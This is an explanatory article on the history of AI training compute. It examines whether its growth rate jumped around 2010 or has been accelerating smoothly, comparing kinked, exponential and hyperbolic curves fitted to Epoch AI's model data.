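# Did AI training compute speed up suddenly around 2010, or has its growth been accelerating all along?

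## The change of trend around 2010 and the question it raises

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, normally counting only the final training run. During training, a computer works through examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs its task well. Researchers track training compute because it is easier to measure than new ideas or data, and because models trained with more compute tend to perform better.

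The training compute of notable models doubled about every 21 months from the 1950s to 2010, and about every six months afterwards. Growth may have switched from one steady rate to another around 2010, when researchers took up deep learning (neural networks with many layers, usually running on graphics chips). Alternatively, the growth rate may have been rising gradually since the 1950s, in which case 2010 is only a convenient dividing point. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains the largest public database of AI models, raised the second possibility in 2024 but did not resolve the question.

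### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), a high-end graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 3090, performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if it runs at full capacity for a year.

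The published totals follow the counting rules in *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database. The rules count a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and accept integer operations for older models that used them. They don't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so a developer's switch to them shows up as growth in compute.

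Developers often train a model several times to choose its settings, but their papers seldom report the trial runs. For that reason, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the source of the doubling times of 21 and six months, includes only the final run. Its totals therefore understate the compute used by a whole project.

Charts of training compute almost always have a logarithmic vertical axis because the range is too wide for a linear one. Epoch AI's table of notable models since 2010 starts with a vision network at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and reaches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025. On a linear chart one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-4, from 2023, would be about four centimetres above the bottom, and GPT-3, from 2020, about half a millimetre. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that many accounts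 treat as the start of deep learning, would be one nanometre above the bottom.

On a logarithmic axis, each equal step upwards multiplies compute by the same amount, usually ten. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. The dispute over 2010 is about whether the line turns a sharp corner there, because growth sped up suddenly, or is part of a long curve, because growth has been accelerating all along.

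### Three ways to state a growth rate

Writers on the subject measure growth in three ways, often without converting between them. One is orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. The others are the factor by which compute multiplies in a year and the time it takes to double.

Let *g* be the growth rate in OOMs a year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^*g* each year and 10^(*g* × *t*) over *t* years. It doubles when 10^(*g* × *t*) = 2, which takes 0.301/*g* years, or 3.61/*g* months. A doubling time of 21.3 months therefore means growth of 3.61/21.3 = 0.17 OOM a year, or a yearly factor of about 1.5. A doubling time of 5.6 months means 0.65 OOM a year, or a yearly factor of 4.4.

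The table compares those two rates with a more recent one from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. The last column shows the total growth each rate would produce over a decade.

| Models and period | Doubling time | OOMs a year | Factor a year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 1952–2009 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 21.3 months | 0.17 | 1.5 | about 50 |
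| Notable models, 2010–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 5.6 months | 0.65 | 4.4 | about 2.8 million |
| Frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 5 | about 10 million |

The size of the change around 2010 depends on the measure. The yearly growth factor roughly tripled, from 1.5 to 4.4, while the rate in OOMs a year, which is the slope on a logarithmic chart, rose 3.8-fold. The doubling time fell by the same factor of 3.8. Sevilla and colleagues round their slopes to 0.2 and 0.7 OOM a year, which can also mislead, because converting 0.2 back to a doubling time gives 18 months instead of 21.3.

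### Where the numbers come from

Some developers publish their models' training compute. For other models, researchers estimate it, mostly with two methods that OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied in 2018 to a small set of well-known systems.

The first method counts operations from the design of the model and the amount of data. To process one example, a neural network does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each connection between its units, so this "forward pass" takes about two FLOP per connection. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs two calculations of about the same size, one for its own parameters and one for the signal sent back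 to the previous layer. The total is therefore three times the forward pass, multiplied by the number of examples and by the number of times training goes through them. For most language models, this simplifies to six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments into which text is split.

The second method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

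Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, allows both calculations, and Epoch AI's *Records* sets them out:

- By counting operations: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- By hardware: 1.72 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 40% utilisation = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The answers differ by about 9%. Agreement that close requires good documentation, which many recent models lack. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is based on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run, and for some closed models the institute estimates compute from test scores. It labels each record by how precise the estimate is likely to be. With 90% confidence, a "confident" entry should be right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

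Even the larger errors are small compared with the more than 20 orders of magnitude that the record spans. Random errors scatter the points around a trend without bending it, unless they drift in one direction over time. Errors matter more for dating a change, because training compute takes about nine months to grow by a factor of 3 at the post-2010 rate but nearly three years at the earlier rate. The older estimates are also rougher. When OpenAI extended its analysis back to 1959, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, which corresponds to about six years of growth at the pace of the time.

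### Epoch AI's database

Nearly all the evidence on the question comes from one collection of AI models. It began as the 123 systems Sevilla and colleagues assembled for their 2022 paper, and Epoch AI now lists 3,731 models in it. Of these, 1,429 have a training compute figure and 1,128 count as notable.

Epoch AI has changed its definition of a "notable" model. Its 2024 analysis of compute trends required a model to meet at least one of four conditions: a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance, or significant use. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which gives the current rules, raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and adds a criterion for training cost, starting at $1 million in 2023 prices. The cost criterion admits models because they used a lot of compute, so it could raise the recent end of a compute trend for notable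 models. The 2024 analysis avoids this problem because it did not use the cost criterion.

In the same 2024 analysis, a frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. (The database's own frontier label now uses the top five.) Training compute may grow at different rates for frontier models and notable models, because the notable models also include many smaller academic systems.

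In June 2026, the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after it, by Epoch AI's count. The early entries come from textbooks and reviews, not a systematic search. This makes the question harder to answer, because any sign that growth was already speeding up before deep learning would lie in the 1950s to the 2000s, where the record is thinnest.

### How the question arose

The first analyses divided the growth of training compute into eras. In a 2019 addendum to its study, OpenAI described "two distinct eras". In the first, from 1959 to 2012, compute roughly tracked Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the second, from 2012 onwards, it grew much faster. Sevilla and colleagues, using data on many more systems, also described a break but dated it to 2010.

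Sevilla and colleagues based the 2010 date on the history of the field. AlexNet's success in 2012 is the usual landmark, but researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips since at least 2006, and by 2010 several deep networks were achieving highly competitive results. The team called the starting date unclear, found no noticeable jump in compute at the transition, and got almost the same growth rates whether they started the new era in 2010 or 2012.

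None of this shows that the change was abrupt. If someone cuts an upward-bending curve anywhere and fits a straight line to each part, the second line will be steeper than the first. Either a sudden change or a smooth acceleration would therefore produce two different slopes.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, mostly covered models released after 2010. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration among notable models in that period. In the conclusion, it wrote that the contrast between the periods before and after 2010 "suggests the possibility of smoothly accelerating growth over time", but it left the question to future work.

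The two readings differ on how compute grew before and after the break. If there was one change, compute doubled about as fast in the 1960s as in the 1990s, moved to a new rate within a few years once deep learning made larger runs worthwhile, and has stayed near that rate since. If the acceleration was smooth, doubling times were already shrinking before 2010 and should have kept shrinking afterward. The 21-month figure would then be an average of slower growth at the beginning and faster growth by the 2000s, and the six-month figure would also be an average.

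A forecaster has to assume, at least implicitly, either a one-time change or smooth acceleration. After a one-time change, the present growth rate is the natural baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that growth of about 5x a year until 2030 would allow training runs roughly 3,000 times larger than today's. Under smooth acceleration, that baseline is too low. If the rate rose steadily from 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude a year over the same five years, training runs could be nearly 18,000 times larger.

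## What a sudden change and a smooth acceleration each predict

A sudden change and a smooth acceleration can each take more than one form. A sudden change might alter only the growth rate of compute, or it might also raise the level. In an acceleration, the growth rate might rise by the same amount every year or by larger and larger amounts. Epoch AI tried only one accelerating curve in its 2024 analysis, and it was the most extreme one, so data that rule out that curve may still fit a milder one.

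### Six shapes of growth

Let *y*(*t*) be the base-10 logarithm of training compute at time *t*, in years, and let *g*(*t*) be the growth rate in OOMs per year. Since *g* is the slope of *y*, a formula for either one determines the shape of the other.

| Shape | Log compute, *y*(*t*) | Growth rate, *g*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | *a* + *g*₁*t* | *g*₁ |
| Kinked exponential | *a* + *g*₁*t* up to τ, then *a* + *g*₁τ + *g*₂(*t* − τ) | *g*₁ up to τ, then *g*₂ |
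| Discontinuous exponential | the kinked formula, plus *J* after τ | *g*₁ up to τ, then *g*₂ |
| Rate rising linearly | *a* + *g*₀*t* + ½*ct*² | *g*₀ + *ct* |
| Rate rising exponentially | *a* + (*g*₀/*k*)(e^(*kt*) − 1) | *g*₀e^(*kt*) |
| Hyperbolic | *a* − *m* log₁₀(*T* − *t*) | 0.434*m*/(*T* − *t*) |

In every row, *a* sets the level of the curve and has no effect on growth. A simple exponential has one growth rate, *g*₁, and predicts the same slope in every period.

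In the kinked exponential, the growth rate changes from *g*₁ to *g*₂ at the break point τ, where the two lines meet. A discontinuous exponential also jumps by *J* orders of magnitude (OOMs) at that date. A jump of one OOM equals 19 months of growth at the post-2010 rate. Fitting a single line across a jump overstates the growth rate. A one-OOM jump in the middle of a 12-year window raises the fitted slope by about 0.125 OOM a year, which turns 4.4x a year into 5.9x.

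If the growth rate rises linearly, it starts at *g*₀ and increases by *c* every year. Log compute is then a quadratic function of time, so its curve on a logarithmic chart is a parabola. This is the gentlest of the three accelerations, but it implies that the growth rate was negative far enough in the past.

A rate that rises exponentially avoids this. It grows by the same percentage each year and doubles every 0.69/*k* years, so it never reaches zero in the past or infinity in the future. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, call the resulting curve a double exponential and trace it to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

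Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at the date *T*. The constant *m* determines how long growth stays slow before then, and the factor 0.434 converts natural logarithms to base 10. Doubling times shrink by the same amount each year, 0.69/*m* years, until they reach zero at *T*. Such a curve arises when a quantity speeds up its own growth. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) describes the world economy this way: a larger economy can produce more new ideas, so it has tended to double faster as it grew.

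A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so no real quantity can follow one all the way. Roodman recalls the best-known example, a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that extrapolated world population to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. Population growth peaked in 1968. A hyperbola can still describe the years before it breaks down, and that is all anyone would propose it for with training compute.

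### Fitting four curves to the same two averages

The fits by Sevilla and colleagues give average growth of 0.17 OOM a year from 1952 to 2010 and 0.645 OOM a year from 2010 to 2022. A simple exponential cannot produce both averages, but the other five shapes can. The calculation below uses only these two averages, not data on individual models, to illustrate how growth differs between the shapes. It leaves out the discontinuous exponential, which has the same growth rates as the kink.

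The published numbers are regression slopes, but the calculation treats them as averages over each period. This is exact when the growth rate rises linearly. Hamon, Tosolini and colleagues (2014) showed in *Simultaneous growth of two cancer cell lines evidences variability in growth rates* that a straight line fitted to a log-quadratic curve has a slope equal to the growth rate at the midpoint of the interval, which is also the average rate. For the exponential and hyperbolic shapes, a regression on evenly spaced data would give a slope up to about 10% below the average, which is close enough here.

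In the linear case, the growth rate rose by 0.475 OOM/year between 1981 and 2016, the midpoints of the two periods. Spread over 35 years, that is an increase of *c* = 0.0136 OOM/year each year. By 2010, 29 years after the first midpoint, the rate had reached 0.17 + 29 × 0.0136 = 0.56 OOM/year, which is a growth factor of 10^0.56, or 3.7x a year.

For the other two, it is easier to start from the totals. Compute has to rise by 58 × 0.17 = 9.86 OOMs in the first period and 12 × 0.645 = 7.74 in the second. The hyperbola must therefore satisfy

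- *m* log₁₀[(*T* − 1952)/(*T* − 2010)] = 9.86
- *m* log₁₀[(*T* − 2010)/(*T* − 2022)] = 7.74

and the solution is *m* = 15.6 and *T* = 2027.6. The same two totals give the exponential shape *k* = 0.046, so its growth rate doubles about every 15 years.

The table gives the growth factor a year that each curve implies at the start of the year shown.

| Shape | 1952 | 2010 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
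| Kink at 2010 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Rate rising linearly | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Rate rising exponentially | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.2 | 2.4 | 16 | about 16,000 |

Two of these curves look implausible even without checking individual models. If the growth rate had risen linearly since the 1950s and matched both averages, compute would have been shrinking by 40% a year in 1952 and would have bottomed out in 1968 at about a seventieth of its starting level. A linear rise might still describe part of the history. The hyperbola reaches infinity in August 2027 and requires growth of 16x a year by 2022, whereas Epoch AI estimates that growth among frontier language models has been about 5x a year since 2020.

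The exponential shape has no such defect. It starts at a modest 8% a year in 1952, passes through both averages and arrives at 10x a year in 2026. A forecaster in 2022 who had only the two averages would have had no grounds for preferring the kink to this curve, and the choice mattered a great deal. Between the start of 2022 and the start of 2026 the kink implies 380-fold growth and the exponentially rising rate about 4,700-fold. (The linear shape gives about 1,000-fold and the hyperbola 280 million.)

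Even better data may not show whether growth changed suddenly or accelerated smoothly. Nagy and colleagues fitted a simple exponential, an exponential with a kink, a double exponential and a hyperbola to six long records of information technology performance. The curves lay close together over the period covered by the data but diverged widely beyond it.

### Looking for changes inside each period

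All four curves in the example pass through the same three points, in 1952, 2010 and 2022. They differ in between, so the useful test is whether the growth rate changed within each period. Cutting each period in half turns this into predictions that someone could check, again as growth factors a year:

| Shape | 1952–1981 | 1981–2010 | 2010–2016 | 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink at 2010 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
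| Rate rising linearly | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Rate rising exponentially | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 6.6 |

The periods before and after 2010 are useful for testing different curves. Before 2010, the hyperbola is the hardest of the three to tell from a kink, because most of its acceleration comes late. After 2010 it is the easiest, because its yearly growth factor should more than double between the first and second halves of that period. The linear shape is the easiest to tell from a kink before 2010 and the hardest after.

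The predicted compute levels also differ more in 1981 than in 2016. In 1981 the hyperbola is a factor of 45 below the kink, the exponential shape a factor of 700 and the linear shape a factor of 500,000. In 2016 the gaps are factors of 11, 3.4 and 1.8. Many individual compute estimates are uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, so a handful of models from 2016 could not separate the kink from the exponential or linear shape, though a few hundred spread over the period might. Data from the early decades would separate them much more easily, but there is little of it.

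A growth rate that rises within a period does not prove smooth acceleration. If the real break came in 2013, an analyst who splits the data at 2010 will find faster growth in the second half of the later period and may mistake this for continuing acceleration. A second break would have a similar effect. A falling rate is more informative, because growth never slows in any of the three accelerating curves. The slowdown that Epoch AI found among frontier models around 2018 is therefore relevant, even though it came well after the supposed break.

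### How weak an acceleration could go unnoticed

The hyperbola in the example accelerates sharply because it has to explain both averages by itself. Other hyperbolas accelerate very slowly. If the date *T* is moved further into the future and *m* is raised to match, the growth rate barely changes over a decade. In the formula that Nagy and colleagues use, the simple exponential is the limiting case of a hyperbola as the date when it reaches infinity moves ever further into the future.

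If a hyperbola reaches infinity in 2100 and averages 0.645 OOM a year from 2010 to 2022, its growth factor rises from 4.0x to 4.9x a year over that period, and it stays within a factor of 1.4 of a straight line on a log plot. If it reaches infinity in 2200 instead, growth rises only from 4.2x to 4.6x a year. No realistic set of compute estimates from such a short window could distinguish this second curve from a constant rate. A test on post-2010 data can therefore exclude hyperbolas that reach infinity soon, but not hyperbolic growth in general, or a slow linear or exponential rise in the growth rate.

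Extended backwards, the hyperbola that ends in 2100 implies average growth of 2.9x a year between 1952 and 2010, about twice the observed factor of 1.5. An acceleration that gentle is too weak to explain why growth was so slow before 2010, so anyone who believes in it still needs a sudden change as well.

### A smooth bend without any acceleration

A smooth curve can also come from adding together two groups that each grow at a constant rate, one slow and one fast. At first the slow group makes up nearly all of the total, so the total grows slowly. The fast group's share rises until it makes up nearly all of the total, which ends up growing at the fast group's rate.

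The teaching notes *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* give an example in which the United States starts with 200 million people growing at 0.75% a year and Mexico with 50 million growing at 3.5%. Neither rate changes, yet the growth rate of the combined population rises from 1.3% to 2.1% over 50 years. In general, when groups grow at constant but different rates, the growth rate of the total rises at a speed equal to the variance of the groups' rates, weighted by group size. The notes credit this rule to the demographer Nathan Keyfitz.

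For training compute, let one group grow at 0.17 OOM a year and the other at 0.645, and let them be equal in size at the start of 2010. The growth rate of the total is then

*g*(*t*) = 0.17 + 0.475*s*(*t*), with *s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.475(*t* − 2010)))

where *s* is the fast group's share of all compute. In 2000 that share is about one part in 56,000, and nobody looking at the total would suspect that the group existed. Growth then rises from 1.7x a year in 2008 to 2.6x in 2010 and 4.0x in 2012. The bend is perfectly smooth, but most of it takes four years. On a chart that covers seven decades it would look like a corner.

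The sharpness of the bend also depends on how the plotted quantity combines the two trends. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) combines a slow exponential *x* and a fast one *y* with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). With *a* = 1, this is the ordinary sum. As *a* grows without limit, it approaches the larger of the two, and the growth rate switches instantly when one overtakes the other. Values below 1, which Hanson interprets as growth modes that complement each other, lengthen the transition. With the two rates above, the main part of the bend lasts about 4/*a* years, so *a* = 0.1 would spread it over about four decades and make it very hard to distinguish from a long acceleration.

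However, nobody plots the total compute of all training runs. Charts of frontier models show the largest runs, which is close to taking the larger of the two groups, so the same history that bends smoothly in the total would show a kink at the frontier. A regression through all notable models averages the logarithms of individual runs. Its trend would be a straight line if the two groups always contributed the same proportions of models, and it bends only if the fast group supplies a growing share of the entries. The shape of the trend can therefore change with how researchers pick models for a database, even when the underlying training runs are the same.

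Many groups, each growing at its own constant rate, can together match every accelerating curve in the first table. Karev proved in *Dynamics of inhomogeneous populations and global demography models* that the average growth rate rises linearly if the groups' rates initially follow a normal distribution, exponentially if they follow a Poisson distribution, and hyperbolically if they follow a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. Hamon and colleagues independently found the linear case and used it to explain why a mixture of two cancer cell lines grown in the same flask did not follow the standard exponential model.

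The exact versions are implausible for training compute. To reproduce the linear curve in the worked example, the groups that dominate in 2022 would need growth rates about 12 standard deviations above the 1952 average. In 1952 they would have accounted for less than one part in 10³⁴ of all compute, when a notable model took tens of thousands of operations to train. Mixing can plausibly explain a bend that lasts several years, or a few such bends in a row, but it can plausibly explain 70 years of steady acceleration only if new, faster groups keep appearing.

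### Smooth curves and smooth causes

A smooth curve can thus have an abrupt cause, and the date of a bend does not give the date of its cause. If a new kind of laboratory appears in a single year and scales up its training runs at a constant fast rate, total compute will bend gradually, and years later. The record can also show a sharp corner in a year when nothing in particular happened, if the fast group had been growing steadily for decades below the frontier and overtook the slow group that year.

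A hyperbola is equally ambiguous. It can come from feedback, where more compute brings in the money or knowledge that makes the next increase faster, or from a mixture of groups that each grow at a constant rate. The two can produce identical curves up to the present, but they diverge later because a mixture can never grow faster than its fastest member. Karev showed that if the groups' rates have an upper limit, growth looks hyperbolic for a long time and then settles into an ordinary exponential at the limiting rate. Feedback has no such limit and keeps speeding up growth until something else, such as money or electricity, runs out.

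The cause of the faster growth after 2010 may therefore matter more to a forecaster than the shape of the trend. If mixing produced it, a forecaster would look at the fastest-growing type of model, which may be language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between 2017 and 2024, compared with 4.1x for all notable models since 2010. But growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5x a year around 2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Their earlier growth reflected catching up, so extrapolating it would have overstated how fast compute at the frontier could grow.

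## Training runs before and after 2010

OpenAI first compared the two periods in 2019, using eleven older results, and Sevilla and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with a much larger collection. Data from the early period is sparse, though, and neither study tested whether growth was already speeding up before 2010.

### Eleven older results

The eleven results are in the 2019 addendum to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which originally covered only models from 2012 onwards. They run from the perceptron, an early neural network that OpenAI dates to 1959, to image classifiers from shortly before AlexNet. OpenAI rebuilt the old models in code and counted their operations where it could. It found that compute had doubled about every two years up to 2012, compared with every 3.4 months in the original study.

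The second-oldest result on OpenAI's chart, after the perceptron, is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to pronounce English text. The two-year doubling time for the first 28 years is therefore just the slope between two points, and compute could have taken almost any path between them. OpenAI also concluded that the booms and busts in AI investment had little effect on training compute. But its chart has no results from the first "AI winter", the collapse of funding in the 1970s, so it cannot show whether that affected compute.

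### The comparison by Sevilla and colleagues

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability condition, much like those in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. The team used its judgement to choose papers from 2020 onwards, because they had little time to collect citations.

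The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute in each period. To measure uncertainty, they drew 1,000 new samples from the data, with some models repeated and others missing, and refitted the line each time. They also multiplied every estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, because different methods of estimating the same model's compute had given results that differed by about that much. The intervals below contain the middle 95% of the results.

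| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 | 0.77 |
| All | 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 | 0.83 |
| All | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 | 0.70 |
| All | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 | 0.58 |
| Record-setting | 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 | 14.4–30.4 | 0.83 |
| Record-setting | 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 | 3.1–11.9 | 0.81 |

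"All" excludes five models that used unusually little compute, more than two standard deviations below others published within 18 months of them. Many came from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. This rule could hardly affect the early period, because a three-year window there contains only one model on average.

The intervals for the two periods are far apart. The shortest doubling time in the early interval, 16.2 months, is 2.6 times as long as the longest in the later one, 6.2 months. Moving the division between the periods to 2012 barely changes this, and excluding the exceptionally large models that companies began training in 2015–16 leaves the later doubling time at 5.6 months.

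Record-setting models, which used more compute than any model before them, show a similar contrast. But the two periods have only ten and seven such models, their intervals nearly touch, and the team warned that outliers can dominate this kind of trend.

An error of a factor of 2 is optimistic for the oldest estimates, since OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. But larger errors would not change the result much, because early models already scatter around their trend by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly 70. Allowing random errors of up to a factor of 10 would widen the early interval by only about 5%.

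Constant errors matter even less. Sevilla and colleagues often assumed that graphics chips ran at 10% of their peak speed. If the true figure was 30%, every later estimate that relies on this assumption is three times too low. That would change the slope of the trend only if the share of such estimates changed over time.

The average growth rates before and after 2010 therefore differ by far more than their errors. However, the fits cannot show whether growth was steady within the early period. The R² of 0.77 means that a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation in log compute, but a straight line can fit accelerating growth at least as well. In the earlier example of an exponentially rising growth rate, the rate increases about 14-fold between 1952 and 2010, yet a straight line fitted to evenly spaced, noise-free points on that curve would have an R² of 0.90.

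The spacing of the data adds to the problem. Nineteen models cover 58 years, and the reference list cites no AI system from 1961 to 1979, so about a third of the period appears to have no data.

### How precisely the data date the change

The team saw no noticeable discontinuity at the transition, and their published fits allow a rough check. At the start of 2010, the early trend line is at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one is at about 10¹⁵. That fivefold gap is small compared with the scatter of individual models. The gap shrinks by 0.475 orders of magnitude for each year back in time, so the lines cross about 18 months earlier, in mid-2008. They also cross in mid-2008 if the data are divided at 2012 instead.

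The yearly figures are too noisy to confirm that date. In Epoch AI's current table of notable models, the median model used 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2009 and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ in 2010. The median rose to 2.6 × 10¹⁶ in 2011 and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ in 2012, before falling to 7 × 10¹⁶ in 2013. Each of these medians comes from only five to ten models.

No single year stands out in the field's history either. Besides the deep networks of 2010, Sevilla and colleagues point to speech recognition. Researchers at a 2009 workshop argued that speech recognition would need deep networks, and by 2012 four leading laboratories had jointly endorsed them. If these developments caused the faster growth, even a "sudden" change would have taken two or three years.

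### Whether the choice of models could explain the contrast

The 123 systems are not a random sample, so the difference in growth before and after 2010 might partly reflect how researchers found and chose them. In particular, few old, small experiments survive in the archives. If the missing ones came mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, the pre-2010 trend line starts too high and rises too slowly, which exaggerates the change around 2010.

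Missing early experiments could shrink the contrast between growth before and after 2010 but not remove it, because no model can use less than one operation. A line that started at 1 FLOP in 1952 and reached the fitted 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 would rise by 0.25 OOM a year, doubling every 14.6 months. That is still more than twice the doubling time after 2010.

Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample to move the early estimate the other way, toward a slightly longer doubling time. Additional little-cited papers would come mostly from recent decades, because those are easier to find, and their small experiments would lower the later end of the early line.

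Choosing models by their influence could also distort the trend. An old paper may have thousands of citations for an idea that took almost no compute to demonstrate. Epoch AI's training compute estimates for two famous systems from the first half of 1960, the perceptron and ADALINE, differ by a factor of about 110,000. If recent models are more often included because they topped a benchmark, and more compute tends to raise benchmark scores, the later trend could be too steep.

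The estimated growth rate since 2010 has nevertheless changed little as the sample has grown. In 2024, Epoch AI tripled the number of compute estimates and found growth of 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Its current figure for growth since 2010 is 4.4x a year, the same as the 2022 estimate. The samples overlap and the selection rules are similar, so these are not independent checks, but they do show that the result doesn't depend on the particular models available in 2022.

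The mix of fields has also changed. Language models make up two of the 18 notable models from 2010–2012 in Epoch AI's table, but 27 of the 62 from 2021. A shift towards a field that uses more compute can raise the average even if no field is growing quickly. However, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to each field for 2009–2022, and found that compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision, every 4.8 months in language and every 6.8 months in a group of smaller fields. The intervals around these estimates all end below nine months. Only games had no measurable trend.

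Individual tasks from Epoch AI's table give a similar picture, although a few hand-picked models are only an illustration:

- **Handwritten digits:** compute rose about 2,800-fold between a 1989 network that read postal codes and a 2009 network for the same kind of task, or 0.17 OOM a year.
- **Neural language models:** compute rose about ninefold between a University of Montreal model from 2000 and a Johns Hopkins model from 2010. Between the latter and GPT-3, in 2020, it rose almost six million-fold.

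Counting only final training runs could distort the growth rate if the share of compute used for trial runs changed over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training in 2024, but such breakdowns are rare. This distortion could fully explain the faster growth after 2010 only if the ratio of total project compute to final-run compute had fallen by a factor of about 500,000 in twelve years.

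### Whether growth was already speeding up before 2010

No published study appears to have tested whether a smoothly accelerating curve fits the whole record since 1950. The formal tests that Epoch AI published in 2024 cover only models from 2010 onwards. But a rough check of the early period is possible, because Epoch AI's current table has compute estimates for 62 notable models from before 2010, more than three times as many as Sevilla and colleagues had.

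| Decade | Models with an estimate | Median FLOP | Largest FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁸ |
| 1960s | 6 | 5.9 × 10⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁸ |
| 1970s | 1 | 5.2 × 10⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁶ |
| 1980s | 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 1990s | 21 | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 2000s | 18 | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

About half of the pre-2010 models in the table have no estimate of training compute. Many of these are not neural networks, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and most of the systems that competed for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The trend therefore mainly describes neural networks.

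A straight line fitted to all 62 estimates rises by 0.18 OOM a year, a doubling time of 20.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues found 21.3 months, so the early average is similar in a larger sample.

Splitting the period in two gives a less clear result. Across 51 models from 1980 to 2009, compute grew by 0.25 orders of magnitude (1.8x) a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.5x to 2.0x. Of the curves in the previous section, the hyperbola (1.7x a year for 1981–2010) and the exponentially rising rate (1.9x) fit this best. The kink (1.5x) is just outside the interval, and the linearly rising rate (2.3x) is well outside it.

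This is weak evidence for acceleration before 2010. The interval assumes the models are independent, but several come from the same paper and used nearly the same compute, so the true uncertainty is larger. The result also depends partly on two unusually large Google models from 2007. Without them, the estimate falls to 1.7x a year and the interval again includes the kink.

Growth from 1950 to 1979 is too uncertain to settle the question. The 11 models from those years give an estimate of 0.14 OOM a year, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.39, a range from shrinking compute to growth of 2.4x a year. The central estimate also depends on a single machine, Theseus, a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze in 1950 and used an estimated 40 FLOP. Without Theseus, the slope is slightly negative.

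Another way to look for acceleration is to fit all 62 models with a curve whose growth rate can rise linearly. In the best fit, the rate rises by 0.004 orders of magnitude a year each year, from 1.1x a year in 1950 to 1.9x in 2010. That increase is about two standard errors above zero. It falls to 1.5 standard errors without the two Google models and rises to about three without Theseus.

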